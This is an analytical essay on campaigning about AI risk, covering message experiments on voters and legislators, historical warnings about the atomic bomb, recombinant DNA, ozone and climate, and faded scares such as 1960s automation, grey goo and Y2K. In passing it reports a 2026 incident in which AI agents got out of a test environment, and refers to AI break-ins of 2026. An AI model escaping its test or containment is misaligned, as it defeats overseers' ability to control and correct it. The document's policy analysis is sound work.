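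### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms that affect people's daily lives, such as those to jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to what they can connect with their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They argue that once the public demands action, governments may adopt independent audits, liability and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks.

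The opposing view is that people who worry about concrete harms will ask for measures that do little about loss of control. A parent frightened by a chatbot, for example, may be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could "stall at shallow or symbolic interventions". California's law on companion chatbots shows that a concrete harm can quickly produce a law, but that the law can be narrow. The LessWrong post cites a counterexample, the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, which helped bring about an Online Safety Act that covered far more than the content she had seen.

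The experiments support the first side on willingness to act. The difference between scores of 14 and 100 is large, and it agrees with the American ranking despite the different methods. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that most people cannot take in a warning about extinction, since five headlines shifted beliefs in two of Hoes and Gilardi's studies. The difficulty seems to be getting people who believe the warning to act on it. In a June 2026 poll reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

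The second side's worry is reasonable but mostly untested. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read about jobs, children or extinction and then asked them to choose between policies such as retraining, age limits, tests of frontier models and a pause. If readers of the jobs message chose retraining and readers of the extinction message chose tests, the critics would be right. The dial tests give some reason to doubt that this would happen. Participants supported all six policies they heard about, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests a campaign can start with concrete harms and still win support for rules on frontier AI, provided it names the rules.

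The choice may also have become less stark since the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a case that doesn't fit their theory easily, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved the public with a story of nuclear war. They explain its effect by pointing out that people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The Hugging Face break-in was far smaller, but it gave campaigners a real case of AI agents getting out of a test, and Engagious found it more persuasive than famous names.

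### Experiments on legislators

Politicians may react differently from the public because they have advisers, party leaders and far more experience of people trying to persuade them. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few experiments on politicians and AI. They worked with a think tank to send each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, and others offered expert information. The control email only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

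In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) found that emails with stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% over a control email, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Ethical and economic arguments did equally well, regardless of party. Legislators from states without AI laws responded more.

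The experiment measured clicks, which are real behaviour and so better evidence than survey answers, but a click is a very small commitment and an aide may have made it. The messages were about issues such as wrongful arrests and competition with China, so the results don't show how legislators would react to a warning about loss of control.

An experiment on topics other than AI came closer to policymaking because its participants were legislators. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators in a southern US state and briefing each on four bills, drawn at random from 16. He could then compare the positions of briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill. The same design could test whether briefings change minds about AI.

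Campaigners have plenty of experience but have run no such comparison. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) draws on more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams. The LessWrong post argues against leading with extinction in public, but it credits ControlAI with using the extinction argument to win public backing from over a hundred parliamentarians. The argument may therefore work better in a private meeting than on a leaflet, though those who accepted a meeting may already have been sympathetic.

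### From a changed answer to a changed vote

Messages usually change attitudes more easily than behaviour. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial of five messages on about 3,500 British adults. All five improved attitudes to protest rights, and three made people more willing to act. Only one increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was just 2 percentage points.

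Larger effects on behaviour are possible. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with chatbots raised the share of people who signed real British petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour. *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy* (Polanco, 2026) tested the short- and long-term effects of videos and articles about farmed animals. People reacted emotionally but did not change their behaviour, and some of the material backfired with usually sympathetic audiences.

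Signing a petition takes a minute, but voting for one candidate means giving up what the other offers on prices or healthcare. Many Americans also agree with neither party on AI.

The link from the public to legislators is even harder to measure. CAST found that each additional screening of the climate film in a constituency was associated with 17% higher weekly odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call, so five screenings were associated with roughly double the odds. But constituencies with many screenings probably also have more activists writing to their MP, and perhaps an MP who was already more sympathetic. A campaign on AI could test whether its events influence MPs by randomly choosing the constituencies where it holds the first ones, then comparing how MPs from those constituencies and the others vote on a frontier AI bill.

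## Earlier cases in which scientists warned governments

Researchers can't run such trials on presidents and prime ministers because there are too few of them to divide into groups. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier dangers that scientists noticed before governments did. Historians have studied four cases closely: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and climate change. Two delays are worth measuring in each case: how long it took for the warning to get a leader's attention, and how long it then took for binding action to follow.

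### Nuclear weapons

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of any process that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard hoped to interest the authorities in funding his research but failed. Wellerstein thinks officials had no good reason to believe Szilard at the time, because much of the patent was wrong and no experiment supported it.

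After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the US Navy in March 1939 and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to brief it. The Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed, according to the official history of the atomic bomb project, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

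Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, whose name a president would recognise. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to stay in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and speed up the experiments. He did not ask for limits on the technology.

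The economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt, had agreed to deliver Einstein's letter in person, but war broke out in Europe and he did not get a meeting until 11 October 1939. Sachs presented his own summary of the letter, and Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Eight days later, Roosevelt told Einstein in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) that he had convened a board to investigate.

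Roosevelt had given the matter his own time, but the board, known as the Advisory Committee on Uranium, moved slowly and received very little money. The Army and Navy gave it $6,000 in February 1940, and the first research contract, for $40,000, came that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million.

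The push came from Britain. According to the museum's page on *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum on how to build a uranium bomb, and a committee codenamed MAUD first met in April 1940 to consider it. In a July 1941 report, the committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to this detailed plan and to the committee's standing in Washington.

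Even so, Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and won the support of the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, had already seen a draft in July, so Briggs can't have caused the whole delay. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt approved the next steps on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The programme to produce bombs began late that year. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the effort as in the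 first three.

Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. The museum calls it vital. Wellerstein doubts that its absence would have changed the date of the bomb, since some other part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee. Grace's longer study of Szilard, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, concluded that the letter led to the committee but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. The spending figures support this view. The letter got a president's attention within ten weeks, but it took a credible estimate of the bomb's size and date, an able official and a war to turn that attention into a large programme.

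The 1939 warning also led to a race to build the weapon. Szilard and Einstein feared a German bomb, and the obvious defence was to build one first. Ord thinks this was reasonable given what they knew. But the German project never came close, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that. Szilard had also tried to slow the spread of the science by asking physicists not to publish. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, and according to MIRI, his paper on the neutrons that fission releases prompted several powers to start weapons programmes.

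Scientists had much less success when they warned against the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr, one of the world's most famous physicists, interested Roosevelt in involving the Soviet Union to avoid an arms race, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum on the long-term dangers, and Einstein urged Roosevelt to see him, as the CERN Courier describes. Roosevelt died in April, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, refused to pass Szilard's arguments on to Harry Truman.

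On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". General Leslie Groves, the project's head, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

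Better delivery might not have helped. A panel of leading scientists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, had already told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb militarily. Bush had the access that Szilard lacked, and in September 1945 he urged Truman to seek international collaboration to avoid a secret arms race, but the race happened anyway. In *Linkpost* (2022), Langosco reviews a report which argues that the atomic scientists failed because they did not understand the institutions around them, and that reliable influence requires being the decision-maker. Langosco accepts the first claim but is not fully convinced of the second. Bush's experience partly supports that doubt, since he got the bomb project going without being president, but nobody below the president managed to get it restrained.

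### Recombinant DNA

Around 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) might escape and spread cancer, and Berg dropped the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people argued over the hazards until midnight, two years before the better-known American warnings.

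By 1973 a new technique had made such experiments easy. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, its members published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new drug resistance and experiments that linked animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that some scientists protested but everyone complied. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, which had failed because one laboratory refused.

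About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They proposed matching precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and keeping some experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this work, issued guidelines based on these proposals on 23 June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its NIH grants. Most companies followed them voluntarily.

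President Gerald Ford had almost no part in regulating recombinant DNA research. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, recalls that his department asked Ford in May 1976 to have all federal agencies coordinate their work, and that the White House did not respond. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to Ford in July, and he finally sent letters to the agencies in September. Fredrickson, by contrast, estimated that the subject took up a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

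Congress considered twelve bills, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none became law. Meanwhile, researchers were finding recombinant DNA work safer than they had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules. Johnson (1982) lists the steps in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. A general revision took effect in January 1979. A year later, NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted that strain. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee decided to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

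The Asilomar conference is often cited as a model of responsible science, but nobody knows whether its precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, concludes that the hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. She gives an example in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of escape. This would halve the harm from a stomach bug, but it would delay a civilisation-ending plague by only about a month. Grace also found that the conference dealt almost entirely with experiments that were already possible, and that its organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

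This could happen quickly because the people giving the warning ran the field and had an interest in regulating themselves before Congress did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies similar conditions across six cases, including a small field, support from respected scientists and a government that looks ready to step in.

### The ozone layer

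Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974, a month before Berg's letter. They had studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction intact, so it can destroy thousands more. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

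The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Many consumers had already stopped buying them, and manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants or to pumps. Refrigeration was harder to change, and other countries did less. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and further talks but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. The models had predicted no loss close to this size. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

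The link between the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol is weaker than the dates suggest. Scientists had not proved that CFCs caused the hole when the treaty was negotiated, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on global models and left Antarctica aside. The hole probably mattered more through its effect on public opinion and on politicians' sense that the atmosphere could produce nasty surprises.

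DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought regulation in the 1970s and largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it accepted the case for international limits and said it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont could therefore expect to sell replacements for the CFCs it gave up. American producers, who already faced a ban on CFCs in spray cans at home, also preferred a treaty that bound their European competitors.

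Ronald Reagan's support came late but was important. Some of his officials wanted to weaken the American position, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan sided with the negotiators in June 1987. He had recently had skin cancer removed from his nose, which may have influenced his decision. His economists had also estimated that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer.

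Britain was among the more reluctant countries during the talks on the Montreal Protocol. Margaret Thatcher, a former research chemist, often shares the credit for the agreement, but her contribution came afterwards. She hosted a conference on the ozone layer in 1989, and at a meeting in London in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, Antarctic ozone should recover by about 2066.

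### Climate change

American presidents heard about carbon dioxide long before they did anything about it. Lyndon Johnson told Congress in 1965 that burning fossil fuels was changing the atmosphere. In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the climate models, and a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to the panel's report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", but governments did little in response.

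In June 1988, during a hot summer and a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the warming was not a natural variation. In September Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the Royal Society, the country's academy of science, that humanity might have begun a huge experiment with the planet. Later that year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review the science for them.

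Governments signed a framework convention at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. It asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels but did not require them to reach that target, largely because George H. W. Bush would not accept binding targets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set binding targets for rich countries. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, and China and India had no targets under it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 22 billion tonnes in 1992 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

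Emissions would probably have risen further without these agreements, which helped create a market for wind and solar power. Many rich countries have cut their own emissions. But global emissions grew for three decades despite a leader's attention, a treaty and a standing scientific panel.

### How long the two steps took

| Case | Warning | Leader's attention | First binding action | Warning to attention | Attention to action |
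|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb: build it first | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Roosevelt, October 1939 | Approval of the project, January 1942 | 10 weeks | 27 months |
| Atomic bomb: limit it | Bohr, 1944 | Roosevelt, 1944 | Partial test-ban treaty, 1963 | Months | 19 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's letter, July 1974 | Ford, September 1976 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 26 months | Action came 3 months earlier |
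| Ozone | Molina and Rowland, June 1974 | Reagan, June 1987 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | 3 months |
| Climate | Charney report, July 1979 | Thatcher, September 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 9 years | 9 years |

Several of these dates are debatable. If the climate row started with Johnson, a leader's attention would come 14 years before the Charney report, and counting the American spray-can ban would cut the ozone delay to four years. In the first row, "binding action" means a commitment of resources, since nobody was trying to pass a rule. Treaties are dated by when they were signed, and they took up to eight more years to enter into force.

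How quickly a leader responds to a warning is a poor guide to how quickly a treaty follows. Roosevelt listened to Bohr within months, but the first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of protest over fallout. Reagan decided on ozone thirteen years after the warning and had a treaty within three months. Kingdon's account of policy windows explains the difference fairly well. By 1987 diplomats had a draft, the main producer had accepted limits, and voters were unlikely to punish politicians for a change of refrigerant. Bohr had a persuasive idea but no Soviet partner or draft treaty, and Churchill opposed the idea.

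The delay for AI also depends on the starting point. Sunak's 2023 speech came 72 years after Turing's 1951 talk but only five months after the one-sentence extinction statement. The European Union's duties for frontier developers took effect 27 months after the statement, although legislators had begun work on the law before it. No treaty on frontier AI exists three and a half years after the statement. This pace is quick or normal compared with ozone and climate, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence that leaders will never act.

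But a normal delay could still be too long. Roosevelt approved the bomb project 27 months after his meeting with Sachs. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute has measured, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone would grow more than thirtyfold in that time. Governments hesitated for thirteen years over ozone depletion and still had time to act, but it is doubtful that they will have that long with AI.

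### How closely AI resembles these cases

Past cases give mixed support to the common expectation that governments will act on AI once it has done visible damage. Recombinant DNA had injured nobody when NIH issued its rules, and the American spray-can ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Climate damage has become much more visible since 1988 without a matching fall in emissions. Visible damage seems to help most when a fairly cheap remedy is already available. The AI break-ins of 2026 were visible, but the harm was small and companies could repair it, so they resemble the hot summer of Hansen's 1988 testimony more than a catastrophe.

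Agreement among experts has also been neither necessary nor sufficient for action. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed Berg's letter but later changed his mind and voted against the Asilomar statement, and the guidelines still went ahead. Climate scientists have agreed on the basics for decades, but that hasn't been enough. In 1941, a distinguished committee moved Washington by estimating how much material a bomb would need and when one could be ready. AI researchers still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and they have no figure comparable to MAUD's ten kilograms for a bomb's critical mass. The closest equivalent so far is the institute's letter to Burnham, which includes measured trends, but a trend in hacking tasks is much weaker evidence about loss of control than a critical mass is about a bomb.

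The lack of substitutes for the most capable AI models greatly weakens the comparison with ozone. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but a company that gives up its most capable model has nothing else that does the same work. Recombinant DNA is a more hopeful comparison, because biologists continued most of their experiments under safer conditions. Testing, security and incident reporting could likewise allow AI work to continue more safely. A pause or a limit on recursive self-improvement is closer to leaving coal in the ground, because it means giving up the benefit itself.

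Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but a small group of companies, mostly in the United States and China, builds frontier AI. CFCs were similar in that a small group of companies made most of them. A few governments could therefore regulate most frontier AI development. None of them has as much power over AI companies as NIH had over biologists, who needed its grants. Control over advanced chips may come closest, since few companies can make them and governments already restrict their export. Regulation could also become harder if training powerful models becomes cheaper or if companies release them for anyone to copy.

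The most worrying similarity between AI and the atomic bomb is military value. CFCs had hardly any, so a country that gave them up lost no advantage over its enemies. In the 1972 convention on biological weapons, states did give up a weapon that genetic engineering might soon have improved, but the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in violation of it. Once leaders believe that a technology may decide a war, a warning about its power is also a reason to build it first, as it was in 1939. AI already helps with hacking and intelligence, and American leaders regularly describe its development as a race with China.

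Ord notes two reasons AI could go better than the bomb. The world is not on the brink of total war, and AI is not itself a weapon. The first difference may matter a great deal, because Roosevelt's committee spent very little until war was close, but it would disappear in a serious crisis between the United States and China. The second difference is less reassuring, because governments may value AI for military purposes even though most people use it for something else.

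On balance, recombinant DNA and ozone are reasonable precedents for rules on AI testing and reporting. A binding limit on how capable AI may become looks more like nuclear arms control, which rivals accepted only after they had built the weapons, or like climate policy, where the benefits of continuing to emit are spread across the whole economy.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

All four cases are famous, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often warnings succeed. A letter that an official threw away leads to no committee, treaty or biography, which makes it harder to find. Szilard's warnings could have been forgotten in this way. If nobody had discovered fission, his 1934 patent would probably be obscure, and Wellerstein thinks his contemporaries were perhaps right to see him as something of a crank.

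Researchers who look for precedents have the same difficulty. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collects examples of past efforts to prevent a risk well in advance, and such efforts are easier to find if they left a patent or an institution. The Center on Long-Term Risk found only six cases of self-governance that seemed somewhat similar to AI, and called such cases rare. Grace worked for MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk, and chose cases for their relevance to AI. Her conclusions are not especially flattering to the people who gave the warnings, which is some reason to trust her findings.

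Selection also makes the delays in the table look too short, because they come only from warnings that eventually led to action. A warning that has gone fifty years without action does not lengthen the average. The table also makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because most other false alarms have been forgotten. Scientists turned out to be right about the bomb, ozone and climate, and only the warning about recombinant DNA was largely a false alarm.

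To get a fairer sample, a historian could take every letter about a technological danger that scientists sent to the White House in, say, 1965 and 1975, and record which letters reached the president, which led to a rule, and which described a real danger. Until someone does that, the four cases can show how a warning succeeds or fails, but not how likely each outcome is.

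## Earlier technology scares that faded

Some technology scares are well documented because powerful people took them up before they faded. In the early 1960s, American presidents worried that automation would put millions out of work. In the late 1990s, governments around the world tried to stop computers from failing on 1 January 2000. In 2003, Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, drew attention to the dangers of nanotechnology. These cases bear on how much leaders should discount a new warning because earlier ones faded.

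### Automation in the 1960s

American unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed new machines. One expert told *Time* that automation was the nation's second most important problem, after peace, according to the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2014). When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in a May 1961 speech, he also asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers.

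In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose 26 signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation". Cybernation meant combining computers with self-regulating machines, which the committee thought could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. But most people could buy goods only because they had jobs, so workers who lost their jobs to machines would buy less, and other workers would then lose their jobs too. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

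The committee had respectable evidence. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or more. The committee estimated that private industry's own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962.

Johnson set up a national commission on automation that year, but not because of the memorandum. In his *Remarks to the Members of the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy* (1964), he had already renewed Kennedy's last request to that committee, which was for a study of automation. He then proposed the commission in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the memorandum's cover letter. The memorandum's signatories mentioned the plan and predicted that it would fall short. A White House lawyer thanked them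 and listed what the president was already doing.

The commission's fourteen members included union leaders, company heads and economists. In the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they rejected the idea that jobs were about to become obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years, which was a real acceleration but not a revolution. They explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. It falls only if

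growth in output > growth in the labour force + growth in output per hour − fall in average hours worked.

Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points would have kept unemployment from rising. Machines helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but total demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long. The remedy was therefore to raise demand through tax policy and public spending.

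Events supported the commission. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date* shows that unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, while the number of people in work rose from 69.3 million to 77.9 million. This happened without anyone slowing automation down. The tax cuts of 1964 and the Vietnam War both raised demand, so the boom doesn't show what would have happened without them. But the memorandum was wrong to predict that raising demand enough would get harder every year.

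The commission still recommended an income floor and public jobs for people who could not find other work. Congress enacted neither as a general guarantee. Three union leaders on the commission, joined by two other members, complained in the report that it lacked "the tone of urgency". They contrasted the country's slow response to human problems with how quickly it acted against military threats.

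The economist Wassily Leontief raised a different objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a 1907 commission on the employment of horses, which would have found that the number of working horses had grown steadily and that each was eating more oats. Cars, trucks and tractors then made most of the horses redundant, and no amount of government spending on oats could have saved their jobs.

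Taylor is wary of claims that the present is completely unlike the past, because such claims often look weaker within a decade. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, explains that automation replaces some labour but makes other labour more valuable. People in the 1960s benefited because they could move to tasks that machines did badly, which few horses could do. The commission had studied only the next ten years, so its success refutes a prediction about the 1960s but is much weaker evidence about machines that could do almost every job.

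### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours. With enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. A runaway swarm that turned living things into more of itself became known as "grey goo".

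The idea reached a wider public after 2000, through Bill Joy's essay and then Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which tiny robots and people fight for survival. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and some linked his worries to grey goo. He had already campaigned against genetically modified food, and ministers did not want another argument of that kind. In June they asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the risks. That December President George W. Bush signed a law that was mainly meant to fund nanotechnology but also required a study covering self-replicating machines.

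In July 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and that the idea belonged in science fiction. He worried about more ordinary hazards. The two academies reported the same month and shared his priorities. They had heard no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, but they thought too little was known about manufactured nanoparticles, which people might breathe in. They recommended that regulators treat these particles as new chemicals.

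Drexler had revised his view by then. He and Chris Phoenix published a paper on 9 June, whose abstract the Foresight Institute reprints. They argued, according to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that machines which do not copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues. He thought that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators but that nobody could build one with the tools of 2004. Phoenix added that it would take deliberate and difficult engineering, not an accident.

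Drexler had an interest in calming people down, because the scare was damaging the field he had helped to found. But his retreat is more convincing because his critics did not expect the accident that people feared either. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought Drexler's molecular machines could never work and accused him of frightening children. The fear faded without a ban or a safety programme, mainly because neither man expected such an accident.

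### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits. To find the age of someone born in 1965, a program would calculate 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 a year later. The program might then stop, or keep running and pass wrong figures to other computers. Engineers also worried about date-sensitive chips in power stations, telephone exchanges and hospital equipment.

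Leaders were slow to respond to the Y2K bug at first. According to a U.S. Senate report, Senator Robert Bennett wrote to President Clinton in November 1997 to complain of a lack of national leadership and suggest appointing a "czar". Three months later Clinton created a council and chose John Koskinen to run it. By 1999 the administration called the bug its top management objective, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years, and one subcommittee graded government departments on their progress. The share of the main departments' critical systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999.

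The United Nations and the World Bank brought together officials from over 120 countries in December 1998, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) opened in Washington two months later to help them share information. By these measures, leaders treated the Y2K bug as far more urgent than they have treated AI risk. But the bug was easier to act on, because everyone knew the deadline, engineers knew how to fix the fault, and no company gained by leaving its own computers broken. Congress therefore needed few new rules, and its two main laws on the bug protected companies from lawsuits.

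The total cost of Y2K is uncertain. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives an official estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, including roughly $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. The cooperation centre put private spending worldwide at $200 billion, while a *Newsweek* journalist estimated a worldwide cost of $500 billion.

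On the day, little went wrong. An American military intelligence system could not process satellite data normally until 3 January. Wind-shear alarms failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have been dangerous in bad weather. Some credit card companies charged customers twice. There were probably more failures than anyone recorded, since 32 countries officially reported none, even though reliable news services had found incidents in many of them.

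### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Critics soon asked whether governments had wasted the money, because countries that spent little seemed to do about as well as those that spent a lot. The cooperation centre compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, and its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that for many systems it would have been better to wait and repair whatever failed.

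The centre replied that countries that started late had paid less for the same work. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code and experts expected the price to pass $4, but it fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Late starters could also learn from earlier tests which equipment was safe to ignore. Some set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. The centre also argued that richer countries depended more on computers, but the index already accounted for the number of systems, so this explains less of the gap than it seems to.

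The officials who defended the spending had organised or overseen the work, so they had reason to call it a success. Some of their own evidence supports the critics. The Senate committee admitted being somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad. Forecasters first expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested 0.001%. The most frightening predictions, such as long power cuts, depended heavily on those chips failing.

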